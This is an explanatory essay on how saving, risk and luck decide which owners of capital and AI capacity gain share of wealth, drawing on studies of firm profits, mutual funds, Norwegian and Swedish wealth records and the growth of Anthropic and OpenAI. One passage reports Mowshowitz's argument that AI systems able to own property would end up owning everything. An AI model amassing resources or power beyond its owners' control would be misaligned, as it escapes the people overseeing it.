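Whether labour stays scarce affects selection among owners as well as inequality between owners and workers. While labour is scarce, heavy saving drives down the return that heavy savers depend on, and people without capital can still build fortunes from their wages. Full automation would weaken both of these checks. Trammell and Patel add that the best AI would give everyone with the same budget the same investment advice, so differences in skill would mostly disappear, but differences in saving would remain.

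Differences in size among owners could make it harder to tell a good strategy from a lucky start. The fastest-growing firms are often private, and large investors can best afford the research needed to value them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. If large owners keep earning higher returns, an early lead will itself raise an owner's fitness.

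### What a higher return does to the growth gap

An owner that reinvests a fraction s of its income and earns a return of r grows at a rate of s × r. If one owner reinvests 95 per cent and another 80 per cent, the gap between their growth rates is 0.15 × r, which is 0.75 percentage points at a return of 5 per cent a year and 15 points at 100 per cent. With 20 per cent volatility and a correlation of one half, that rise in the return cuts T from about 710 years to less than two.

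Trammell and Patel observe that most American charitable foundations must spend 5 per cent of their assets each year. At a return of 5 per cent, this rule takes all of a foundation's income and stops it growing. At 100 per cent, it takes a twentieth, so the foundation becomes the owner that reinvests 95 per cent of its income. The 100 per cent figure is only an illustration, but Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 per cent.

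The gap widens to 15 points only if both owners keep spending the same share of their *income*. At a return of 5 per cent, they spend 0.25 and 1 per cent of their *wealth* each year. If they kept spending those fractions, the gap would stay at 0.75 points however high the return rose. Blume and Easley's traders with logarithmic utility behave this way, so higher returns would not speed up selection among them if they differed only in patience. Higher returns do speed up selection if owners' spending rises with their income, or if some owners have goals that are easier to satisfy than others.

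Volatility would probably change too. If AI made everything happen twenty times as fast, a single year would contain as many ups and downs as twenty years do now, and yearly volatility would rise from 20 to about 89 per cent. T for the 15-point gap would then be about 36 years, which is still much shorter than 710 but long enough for luck to affect the outcome a good deal.

### Two objections to the argument about capital

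In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that returns would stay high. He argues that labour's share of income can fall to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, or if capital grows without limit relative to labour. Unlimited growth requires the return on capital to stay above what savers demand for ever, however much capital accumulates. A shortage of land or energy could prevent that. Rapid progress also makes last year's machines obsolete, so part of each year's income must go to replacing them. He thinks capital's share might rise to 50, 60 or 70 per cent and then stop.

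These points weaken the claim about workers more than the claim about owners. Even if workers kept 40 per cent of all income, the owners who saved most could still take over the rest. Obsolescence slows selection, but perhaps not by much. If chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year, a return of 100 per cent before depreciation becomes 70 per cent after it, and the gap between the two owners falls from 15 points to 10.5. A limit to growth would slow selection more. If extra capital eventually earned only the 3 to 5 per cent that Albrecht suggests savers require, the gap would shrink to less than a point. Selection would then mostly happen during the years of rapid growth, although owners willing to accept the lowest returns could keep gaining on the others afterwards.

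In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds some of the unstated premises hard to believe, including that people remain the main owners of capital. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with all of it, because the best returns would go to AI systems instructed to seek them.

If AI systems are obedient, this objection applies to their owners instead. A system told to maximise returns is carrying out its owner's strategy, and an owner who gives that instruction and never withdraws money will grow richer than an equally skilled owner who spends some of it. Trammell and Patel expect some wealthy people to bind their heirs to such plans through trusts, or through AI systems that can commit to a policy. Competition would then favour goals that can be postponed, and the fastest-growing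 owner might be one that never spent anything on its goals.

Mowshowitz also doubts that courts and governments would keep respecting property rights at any scale. How much this matters depends on the growth gap. At a gap of 0.75 points, the law would have to protect both owners' holdings for about seven centuries before strategy was likely to outweigh luck, compared with two years at a gap of 15 points and today's volatility.

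## Luck and lasting differences in the performance of firms

The calculations about competing owners assumed that each owner's growth rate was known. For real firms, we can observe only results, and must infer how much of a firm's success came from its lasting traits and how much from luck. Researchers have tried to separate the two for about forty years, mostly by studying profits.

### Dividing up the differences in profit

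The usual method is variance decomposition, which splits the differences in profitability among businesses into parts with different sources. Vanneste (2017), in *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?*, writes the model as

profit rate = m + Y + I + C + B + e

Here m is the average over all businesses and years, and Y is the effect of the year, such as the effect of a recession. I is the effect of the industry, C the effect of the corporate parent and B the effect of the particular business. The residual, e, is whatever remains in a given year. A "business" means everything that one company does in one industry, so Berkshire Hathaway's railway, insurance and power operations count as three businesses with the same parent.

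Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average business earns 8 per cent a year on its assets. Railways earn 2 points more than that, Berkshire's businesses earn 1 point more than others in their industries, and its railway usually earns another 3 points. The railway should earn 14 per cent in an ordinary year. If it earns 11 per cent, the residual is −3 points. Researchers estimate these effects for thousands of businesses and calculate how much of the total variance in returns comes from each source.

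Richard Schmalensee found that industry mattered most to firms' performance. Rumelt (1991), in *How much does industry matter?*, later reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He used reports that American manufacturers had filed with the Federal Trade Commission for 1974 to 1977, and having several years of data let him separate stable effects from fluctuating ones. McGahan and Porter (1997), in *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?*, repeated the analysis for American public companies in all sectors, with data from 1982 to 1994. Many other replications followed. Wang and Coff (2022), in *On the Matter of How Much Industry Matters*, suspect that these were partly a search for a markedly different answer. Vanneste pooled 16 studies with about 225,000 yearly observations.

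| Source of variance in profit rates | Rumelt (first sample) | McGahan and Porter | Vanneste's pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 8% | 19% | 8% |
| Corporate parent | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| Particular business | 46% | 32% | 36% |
| Year, or industry in a particular year | 8% | 2% | not separated |
| Residual | 37% | 48% | about 42%, including year effects |

The percentages in McGahan and Porter's column add up to more than 100 because businesses with better corporate parents tended to be in less profitable industries. The two effects partly cancelled each other out, which takes about 5.5 points off the sum.

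McGahan and Porter also found that industry mattered less in manufacturing than in services, hotels or retail, which may explain part of the difference from Rumelt. The method may explain another part. Vanneste simulated industries and businesses with equally strong effects and measured those effects with sums of squares, as many studies do. With two businesses in each industry, industry appeared to account for 51 per cent of the differences and business for 19 per cent; with 167 businesses in each, the figures were 33 and 38 per cent. Vanneste therefore based the pooled estimate on variances, which hardly depend on sample size.

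Comparing variances exaggerates the differences between effects, because variances are squared standard deviations. The business effect is more than four times as large as the industry effect when Vanneste compares variances, but only about twice as large in standard deviations.

In a contest among AI owners, the corporate effect is closest to the effect of an owner's strategy, because it measures what all the businesses of one parent have in common. It is hard to measure for a company with a single business. If Anthropic earned more than other AI companies, the method could not separate the effect of its ownership from the effect of its business.

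### Why the residual is not the same as luck

In the table, the residual accounts for between a third and a half of the differences in profit, and lasting qualities account for the rest. The residual includes some skill and accounting errors as well as luck. For example, if a company's engineers have one brilliant idea that raises its profit for a single year, the method puts the gain in the residual.

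Stable effects can also come from luck. A farmer who happens to own land above an oilfield will be more profitable than other farmers for decades, and this luck would appear in the decomposition as a large and lasting business effect.

Luck that builds up over time causes a larger problem. Suppose thousands of identical businesses start with the same profit rate, and each one's rate then moves up or down at random every year from its previous level. A standard decomposition that ignored this history would attribute two-thirds of the variance to lasting differences between the businesses. The figure is the same whether the data cover four years or forty, because their profit rates keep drifting apart.

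Longer records do help if luck fades. If 70 per cent of any deviation from the average carries over to the next year, the same method attributes 57 per cent of the variance to lasting differences with four years of data and 29 per cent with thirteen. Researchers can correct for fading luck in their models, but they first have to know how quickly it fades.

### How random walks produce long leads

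Denrell (2004), in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, made a more general version of this argument. When one firm has been more profitable than its rivals for many years, economists often infer that it must have been different from the start. Denrell showed that identical firms are also likely to develop lasting differences if their resources grow or shrink at random, because one random walk often stays ahead of another for a surprisingly long time.

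When chance alone determines the relative size of two identical owners, the lead changes hands less often than most people would expect. If the owners start level and a random shock, equally likely to favour either, changes their relative size each year, there is a 25 per cent chance that the same owner is ahead at the end of every year for twenty years. There is a 48 per cent chance that one of them is ahead in at least eighteen of those years, and only a 3 per cent chance that each leads for exactly ten. If a fresh coin toss decided each year's leader instead, the chance of the same leader in all twenty years would be about one in half a million.

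The difference arises because each year's shock adds to the ones before it. An owner that pulls well ahead in the first few years loses its lead only after a long run of bad luck. Denrell also put the idea into a standard economic model, in which firms choose how much to produce and their costs follow a random walk. Firms with lower costs make more profit, and that advantage can persist for a long time even though it arose only by chance.

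Denrell concluded that persistent profits are not necessarily strong evidence that firms differed to begin with. He added that people may still find such evidence persuasive, because long leads look so unlike most people's idea of randomness. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* goes further and proposes a "random school of thought", which would treat random variation as a serious explanation for many regularities in organisations' performance.

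Chance could produce lasting success, but it may not usually do so. In 2012, Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed tested this with records of American companies from 1965 to 2008. They calculated how often firms would stay near the top if all firms had the same chances of moving between ranks from one year to the next. Real firms stayed there more often, so some of their lasting success was probably not due to luck.

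The result of such a test depends heavily on the comparison chosen. If the ranks of 5,000 firms were shuffled at random each year, practically none would spend ten years in a row in the top tenth. If every firm in the top tenth had a 70 per cent chance of staying there for another year, about 20 of the 5,000 would manage it by luck. If 60 firms did so, perhaps 40 would have had some real advantage, but nobody could tell which 40 from their records alone. With only five owners of AI capacity, it is not possible to estimate how many more have succeeded than would be expected by chance.

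### Whether the better firms grow faster

Even a real and lasting advantage changes an owner's share only if it makes the owner grow faster. In the invented case of the five owners, all earned exactly 10 per cent a year on their capacity, so a decomposition of their profits would find no differences. Yet the magnate grew twice as fast as the foundation, because it reinvested twice as much of its income. Conversely, a highly profitable firm that pays all its profits to its shareholders affects market shares no more than an unprofitable firm that stays the same size.

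Evolutionary economists usually assume that fitter firms grow at the expense of others. They express this with the replicator equation, which Kaldasch (2012), in *Evolutionary Model of the Growth and Size of Firms*, derives for competing products:

growth rate of a product's sales = its fitness − the average fitness

Kaldasch calculates a product's fitness by multiplying how much buyers prefer it, how many potential buyers there are at its price and how far the maker's output exceeds its current sales. Because of the last factor, a bakery that never bakes more loaves than it sold the day before has zero fitness in this model, and its sales will not rise however much people like its bread.

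The statistical evidence suggests that many successful firms do not grow much faster than less successful ones. In a 2007 study of French manufacturers, Alex Coad found that a firm's profit rate had hardly any influence on how fast it grew afterwards. In a 2010 comparison of French and Italian manufacturers, Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues likewise found that productivity and profitability were only weakly linked to growth.

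There are several possible reasons. Some owners prefer a comfortable small firm to a large one. A firm can raise its profit rate by charging more and selling less. Rapid expansion also lowers profits while it lasts, because it costs money. Whatever the reasons, these results imply that competition among ordinary firms shifts market share towards the better ones quite slowly, and that much of a firm's growth is hard to predict.

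These manufacturers were run by people, and most had limited reasons to expand. An owner of AI that wanted as much capacity as possible and could spend its income directly on more chips might show a much closer link between profit and growth. So far, however, the leading AI companies have relied heavily on outside funding.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent to $17 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's grew by nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable costs, was 15 per cent. OpenAI's adjusted margin, however, was −109 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI今年Q3营收首次达百亿美元，环比大增近50%* (2026), so its adjusted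 costs were more than twice its revenue.

The two companies may calculate their margins differently, and one quarter is weak evidence. But a company that spends twice its income can keep growing only if investors fund it, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. For now, fitness among AI companies depends on what investors expect as well as on what the companies earn.

### Anthropic's growth against OpenAI's

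Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest recent example of two AI owners growing at very different rates. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to You. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Growth this fast is easier to compare in logarithms. The gap in yearly growth is ln 4 − ln 3, or 0.29, so Anthropic's spending rises by a third each year relative to OpenAI's. If two owners started with equal spending and their growth rates kept differing by that much, the faster-growing one would have 57 per cent of their combined spending after one year, 76 per cent after four and 95 per cent after ten.

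This would be very strong selection. Differences of one or two percentage points a year, like those between the invented owners, can take centuries to outweigh luck. With a volatility of 20 per cent and a correlation of one half, a gap of 0.29 would outweigh luck in about six months. If fast-growing AI companies have a volatility of 100 per cent, it would take about 12 years, still short compared with the life of many large companies.

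All this depends on the gap lasting, and other measures of growth suggest it may not. The table below compares several of these measures, and its last column is calculated from the growth rates.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap in yearly log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing, recent trend | 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 0.29 |
| Annualised revenue, from the time each reached $1 billion to early 2026 | 10-fold a year | 3.4-fold a year | 1.1 |
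| Quarterly revenue, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 12-fold | almost 3-fold | about 1.4 |
| Quarterly revenue, second to third quarter of 2026 | 47% in the quarter | nearly 50% in the quarter | about 0 |

The second row comes from an analysis that Epoch AI published early in 2026. Epoch AI predicted that Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's by the middle of the year if recent trends continued, but warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get larger. The prediction was about right. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*).

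Anthropic's growth advantage disappeared in the next set of results. If both companies had followed the earlier trend, Anthropic's revenue would have grown by 78 per cent in the third quarter and OpenAI's by 36 per cent. Instead they grew at about the same pace. Anyone who had treated the trend as a fixed difference in fitness would have correctly predicted that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI, but would have missed the later convergence in their growth rates.

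Part of Anthropic's advantage probably came from its smaller size. A company with $1 billion in revenue can grow tenfold by taking customers from a larger rival, as You and Bye point out, but a company that already leads has fewer left to take. If growth rates depend on size in this way, they can differ widely for a while even when neither company has the better strategy.

### What a few years of growth can show

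Errors in the figures are also large compared with the gap. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion, down from the $70 billion reported earlier. That correction is 0.34 in logarithms, more than a year of the gap in spending on computing. The two companies have also counted revenue in different ways.

Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, too. Nolan reports that Anthropic has been buying a good deal of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If the short-term share has grown, Anthropic's capacity has grown more slowly than its spending.

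Even if the figures were perfect, luck could explain the gap. Suppose luck makes the difference between the two companies' annual log growth vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average gap over three years would then have a standard error of 0.29, as large as the gap itself. Two equally good companies would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. It would take about 12 years of data for the gap to be twice its standard error, and the companies would have to keep the same strategies throughout.

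The swing of 0.5 is an invented figure, but a modest one for this industry. Anthropic's log growth fell by that much in a single quarter, from 0.89 to 0.39. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic’s CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026) quotes the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, saying that small movements in growth rates compound into "very, very different outcomes". A company that grows by 12 per cent a month will be about 54 per cent larger after two years than one that started at the same size and grew by 10 per cent a month. A late delivery of chips or a popular new feature could easily change monthly growth by two percentage points for a few months.

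Comparing the most successful companies after the fact makes chance differences look more meaningful than they are. If five identical AI companies each had independent luck about as large as in the example, the fastest would, on average, outgrow the slowest by nearly 0.5 a year over three years. Anthropic and OpenAI attract attention because they grew so much. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as these two, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

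Both companies have also had few independent successes. You and Bye write that the launches of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold, after which growth slowed to threefold a year. They suggest that the surge in 2026 may have come from coding agents reaching a critical level of ability around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5. On this reading, each company has had one large burst of growth. Anthropic may have foreseen the demand for coding agents better than its rivals did, or it may have made one of several reasonable bets and been lucky.

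Fast growth can also come from taking more risk. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and other infrastructure and roughly half of it before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. Customers mostly pay for what they use and can leave, and the company warns in its filing that its commitments may rest on "revenue expectations that may not be realized". The commitments will look like excellent planning if demand keeps growing, but if it stalls they could ruin the company even after years of growing faster than its rivals, just as a rare disaster can ruin an investor whose good record came from taking large risks.

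Repeated successes would be better evidence of a superior strategy than one average growth rate. If two companies released competing models in twenty rounds, and luck alone decided each round independently, a given company would win fifteen or more rounds only about 2 per cent of the time. But the rounds are not independent, because a company can spend the revenue from one successful model on chips and researchers for the next. One early stroke of luck can therefore improve its chances in every later round.

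## Luck and skill in investment returns and large fortunes

A long run of good years would be strong evidence of skill if an owner were one of only five, but it is weak evidence when thousands of people are trying. Thousands of investment funds report results every month, so economists have studied luck and skill among them in far more detail than anyone can among AI companies.

### Ten winning years in a row

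Suppose 10,000 investors pick shares by tossing coins, so each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. About 5,000 beat it in the first year, and about 312 beat it in all of the first five years. After ten years, about ten investors have beaten the market every year, because 10,000 divided by 2¹⁰ is 9.8. About half of those ten will fail in the eleventh year.

A little skill hardly changes this. If 100 of the 10,000 investors had a 60 per cent chance of winning each year, the expected number of perfect records would be 0.6 among the skilled and 9.7 among the rest. Someone with a perfect record would have only a 6 per cent chance of being skilled.

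Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members who remain. Suppose coin-tossers with fewer than four winning years out of ten give up and disappear from the records. This removes 17 per cent of them, and the rest average 5.5 winning years, although none has any skill.

Luck alone would give one of five owners a perfect ten-year record about once in 200 tries. But if the five are all that remain of a thousand AI companies, the calculation should include all thousand, and the chance that at least one of the thousand would have a perfect record by luck is 62 per cent.

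### Funds compared with simulated funds

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) examined whether 3,156 actively managed American stock funds performed better between 1984 and 2006 than would be expected from luck alone.

The first step is to subtract the return a fund earns for taking risk. Cochrane and Moskowitz explain in *Luck versus Skill* that a fund can raise its average return by borrowing money to invest in the whole market, which takes no skill. Economists therefore calculate a fund's alpha, the average return it earns beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar risks. Fama and French divided each fund's alpha by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, so that a short or erratic record would count for less.

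They then subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns. This left funds with realistic ups and downs but no advantage over the passive portfolio. They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the data, allowing repeats, and calculated the score every fund would have had. They did this 10,000 times, using the same months for all funds in each run because funds tend to rise and fall together. The table compares the average simulated scores with the real ones.

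| Rank among funds | Simulated funds with zero alpha | Real funds after fees | Real funds before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, real funds did worse than simulated ones at almost every percentile. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3 per cent a year, but the 90th percentile was higher in about nine in ten simulations. Only the top 3 per cent of funds did about as well as their simulated counterparts, and Fama and French expected even those funds to do no better in future than a low-cost index fund.

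Before fees, the real scores are more spread out at both ends than the simulated ones, so some managers are better than chance and others are worse. To estimate how much better, Fama and French gave the simulated funds varying amounts of skill until the results matched the real scores. The best fit was a standard deviation in skill of about 1.25 percentage points a year, so about one fund in six has a true advantage larger than that.

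The average margin of error for a single fund was 3.4 points a year, nearly three times the 1.25-point spread in skill. If skill and this error were the only sources of variation, skill would account for about 12 per cent of the variance in measured alphas. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites a similar estimate by Bradford Cornell, that random noise makes up about 92 per cent of the variation in fund performance. By a rough calculation, a fund with a true advantage of 1.25 points a year would need more than 250 years of results before its alpha was twice its margin of error.

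Other researchers have disputed the method. In 2006 Robert Kosowski and colleagues ran a similar test but simulated each fund separately, and found that a good number of funds did have skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried both tests on artificial data in which they knew which funds were skilled. The Kosowski test often found skill where there was none. Fama and French's test often missed it, even in funds with an advantage of more than 10 per cent a year. Their test includes funds with very short records. A simulation that draws only a few of those funds' months can give them absurdly high scores, which sets the standard too high for real funds. After correcting this problem, Harvey and Liu got results between those of the two tests. The choice of test matters less for British funds. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*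 (2016) applied both and found under each that the average manager could not beat the market after fees.

### Skill measured in money

In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2014) propose measuring a manager's skill by value added, which is the fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, multiplied by the fund's size. A manager who beats the benchmark by 1 per cent with $10 billion adds $100 million, while one who beats it by 10 per cent with $1 million adds only $100,000. They object to judging managers by percentage returns because investors give more money to managers who do well, and a larger fund is harder to invest profitably, so a good manager's percentage advantage shrinks.

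Their example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. The value he added rose from less than $1 million a month in his first five years to more than $20 million a month in his last five. His advantage over the benchmark fell from 2 per cent a month to 0.2 per cent, which might suggest that his early success was luck, but the fund had grown from about $40 million to more than $10 billion.

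Berk and van Binsbergen applied the measure to 5,974 funds from 1977 to 2011, with Vanguard's index funds as the benchmark. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, or $270,000 a month, and differences between funds lasted for up to ten years, which is hard to explain by luck. Yet the median fund lost $20,000 a month, and only 43 per cent of funds added any value. Survival also accounts for part of the average, because funds that lasted longer get more weight. Counting every fund equally cuts the average to $140,000 a month.

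The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since both find some skilled managers before fees and neither finds that investors beat the benchmark after fees. They do disagree about whether investors lose by choosing active funds. Berk and van Binsbergen find that investors' returns after fees were about the same as the benchmark's. Fama and French find a loss of nearly 1 percentage point a year and count it as evidence against the theory behind Berk and van Binsbergen's measure, which predicts no loss.

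For owners who compete for shares of total wealth, the percentage advantage matters more than the sum of money. Lynch's skill added about 27 per cent a year when the fund was small and about 2.4 per cent a year when it was large. If the advantage from skill at running AI capacity shrank with size in the same way, the best owner would gain share quickly at first, then slow down well before it held everything. But Lynch's fund grew mainly because investors kept adding money, and an AI company that depends on outside funding could also keep gaining share after its returns had become ordinary.

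### Persistent returns in Norway

Few large fortunes come from choosing shares for a fund. Most rich people own businesses and property, and outsiders seldom see what these earn. Norway is an exception, because its wealth tax requires people to report what they own.

*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used these records to calculate the yearly return on the net worth of every Norwegian taxpayer from 2005 to 2015. The average return, weighted by wealth, was 3.8 per cent after inflation. People at the 90th percentile of wealth earned returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Much of this gap comes from the bottom of the range, where people pay interest on large debts.

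To separate lasting differences from passing ones, the economists first predicted each person's return from age, education, wealth, types of asset and exposure to market risk. These factors explained about a third of the variation in returns. The economists then added a permanent advantage or disadvantage for each person, which raised the explained share to half. The person at the 90th percentile of these permanent effects earned 7.7 percentage points a year more than the person at the 10th.

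About 27 per cent of the variance that the observable factors left unexplained was permanent, and 73 per cent was temporary. At that ratio, the permanent differences would outweigh luck after about three years.

As with firms' profits, the permanent part may include luck, such as one investment that paid well for all eleven years. But Fagereng and colleagues found almost no sign that one year's unexplained return carried over to later years, as it would if luck built up in a random walk.

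Persistence mattered much less for private businesses. Observable factors explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in their returns, and adding permanent effects raised this to about 8 per cent. The permanent effects had a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, but temporary fluctuations were even larger. An owner of AI capacity is probably more like a private business owner than like someone with a savings account and a flat.

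Children inherited little of their parents' ability to earn high returns. When a father's permanent effect on returns was 10 points above average, his child's was, on average, only 1.3 points above. An inherited fortune may therefore keep its size but lose most of what made it grow, unless the heir also inherits the advisers or machines that managed it.

### Pay for risk in Sweden

Neighbouring Sweden also has detailed wealth records, but Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings*, drew a different conclusion from them. For all Swedish households from 2000 to 2007, they estimated expected returns based on how far each household's assets rose and fell with markets. Households between the 30th and 90th percentiles of wealth could expect to earn 4.5 to 5 per cent a year more than a safe investment, while the richest 0.01 per cent could expect 8.3 per cent more.

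Bach and colleagues found that nearly all of this advantage was compensation for risk. After adjusting for risk, they found that the rich were no better than anyone else at choosing shares or private businesses. They found the same pattern among American charitable foundations over 28 years, where larger foundations earned more only because they held more shares.

The very rich also took a lot of risk that earns no extra expected return, because much of their wealth was in one or two companies. The volatility from such risks was 27.5 per cent a year for the top 0.01 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for households in the ninth decile. By the half-variance rule, this lowers compound growth by 3.8 points a year for the richest households and by 0.2 points for those in the ninth decile. The difference cancels nearly all of the richest households' higher expected return, so the wealth of a typical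 household in the top 0.01 per cent would grow about as fast as that of one in the ninth decile.

The top group's share of wealth can still grow, because bad luck in one household's company cancels out good luck in another's. In a summary on VoxEU, Bach and colleagues calculated that the share of all wealth held by the top 0.01 per cent would grow by 4.5 per cent a year if households reinvested their returns. Luck would average out much less among a handful of owners. Bach and colleagues estimate that annual compound returns over a generation have a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points among the richest 0.01 per cent. After thirty years, a household with returns one standard deviation above the average would have roughly eight times as much as an average one.

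The two countries' results differ partly because the studies valued private firms differently. The Norwegian study divided a firm's profits by its tax value, while the Swedish one estimated what the firm would sell for. Norwegians also own few shares, so market risk explains less of the variation in their returns. Fagereng and colleagues also tried a market-based valuation and still found large permanent differences in returns.

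Their best evidence that risk is not the whole explanation comes from bank deposits. The Norwegian government insures deposits up to 2 million kroner, so smaller accounts carry no risk, yet some people consistently earned more interest on them than others. Better-educated people tended to choose banks that paid more. Some people therefore manage money better, but this modest skill does not explain how someone becomes a billionaire.

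In selection among owners, the extra return earned by taking risk is a real difference in fitness, even though earning it takes no talent. An appetite for risk can last a lifetime, and Bach and colleagues found that twins tended to have similar expected returns. But only market-wide risks earn a higher expected return. An owner who bets everything on one company also bears the risk specific to that company, which mostly slows the growth of the owner's wealth.

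### A few winning companies

The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder measures the wealth a company creates as the difference between what its shareholders gained and what they would have earned on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the American government. In his first study, covering 1926 to 2016, 58 per cent of American stocks did worse than Treasury bills over their lifetimes, and 4.3 per cent of companies accounted for all the net wealth created, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills*.

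His update, which runs to the end of 2025, attributes half of the wealth created in a century to just 46 firms, according to *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026). The Evidence-Based Investor adds that the median stock of the 29,754 studied lost money, while the average return was more than 30,000 per cent.

Some of those 46 firms were probably exceptionally well run, but compounding produces similar results among identical companies. Suppose a thousand companies each have expected growth of 8 per cent a year and volatility of 40 per cent, and each has its own luck. After thirty years, the average company has grown elevenfold, but the median one has not grown at all, because volatility drag cancels the entire 8 per cent. The top 1 per cent of companies hold about 45 per cent of the total value.

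Suppose each company has a founder who never sells a share. Only about 14 per cent of the founders beat the average return, which is roughly what an investor who bought a little of every company would get. But about 18 of the thousand founders multiply their money more than a hundredfold, which no diversified investor could do. A list of the richest people would therefore consist almost entirely of founders who held on to one company, even though holding on was a poor choice for most founders.

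With only five such founders, there is a 48 per cent chance that none of them reaches the average. Holding one company can look hopeless in a group of five and brilliant in a group of a thousand, even though its prospects are the same in both.

### How the richest Norwegians became rich

In *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy*, Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues followed Norwegian households from 1993 to 2019 to find out why, between the ages of 45 and 64, the top 0.1 per cent had so much more wealth than the median household. Higher saving rates explained 36 per cent of the difference, inheritances 31 per cent, higher returns 28 per cent and higher earnings from work only 5 per cent.

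A quarter of these households started out owing more than they owned, and the researchers call them the New Money. In an earlier version of the study, Ozkan, Salgado and colleagues attributed 46 per cent of this group's extra wealth to saving, 34 per cent to returns and 16 per cent to earnings. The Old Money households inherited a great deal and added to it through more modest saving and returns.

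For AI owners, saving corresponds to reinvestment, and inheritance to a head start. Returns reflect skill, luck and compensation for risk. The study supports the view that reinvestment matters at least as much as skill, but it starts from people who became very rich, so it too has a survivorship problem. Others may have saved just as much but invested in companies that failed, and they would not be in the top 0.1 per cent. Wealth can also cause high saving, since someone with a billion kroner would find it hard to spend the income. A lucky investment can therefore raise a person's saving rate, and the decomposition would attribute some of the later growth to saving.

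### Owners with equally good advisers

If all owners had equally good AI advisers, most differences in investment skill would disappear, as Trammell and Patel expect, and some of these findings would no longer apply. Fama and French point out that, before costs, one active investor can beat the market only if another falls behind it. An owner with a first-rate adviser would make few mistakes for others to exploit. If the spread of skill among funds halved, skill would account for about 3 per cent of the variance in their measured alphas instead of 12, so a good record would be even weaker evidence of skill. The Norwegian differences in bank interest should almost disappear, because any competent adviser would find the bank with the highest rate.

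Differences among private businesses would probably shrink but not vanish. An AI adviser could run two factories equally well, but only one might have a patent, cheap electricity or a contract for chips. Advisers with the same ability may also have different information.

Owners would still take different amounts of risk, because an obedient adviser can explain the dangers of an investment but will take as much risk as its owner chooses. It would probably tell a founder with a single large stake to sell most of it and diversify. A founder who mainly wanted to be rich would have good reason to agree, but one who wanted to control what the company's AI systems do might refuse, because selling could mean losing that control. Some of the largest fortunes would then still depend on the luck of a single company.

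Saving and inheritance would matter at least as much as before. Good advice does not change how much a foundation wants to spend on hospitals, or who owned the chips at the start. If it led owners to hold similar assets, they would share the same good and bad luck, and differences in saving might become visible sooner.

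## Whether competitors converge on one growth strategy

If every owner had an equally good AI adviser, they might all end up with the same growth strategy. Competition could then no longer favour one strategy over another, although the owners might still want very different things. Similarly, biologists have long argued over whether species that face the same problem usually arrive at the same solution.

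### Contingency and convergence

Stephen Jay Gould thought history matters too much for evolution to converge on one outcome. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, he imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve a second time, even in a million replays, because small early accidents would send life down other paths. Biologists call this dependence on past accidents contingency.

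The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that life has surprisingly few options. His evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar features. Flight, for example, evolved at least twice and perhaps four times among the theropods, the dinosaurs from which birds descend. Some other Triassic reptiles looked so much like dinosaurs that palaeontologists misidentified their remains as dinosaur fossils.

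In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) warn that lists of cases of convergent evolution are hard to interpret. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators lived in similar conditions and never evolved them. Elephants, chameleons and octopuses each evolved only once.

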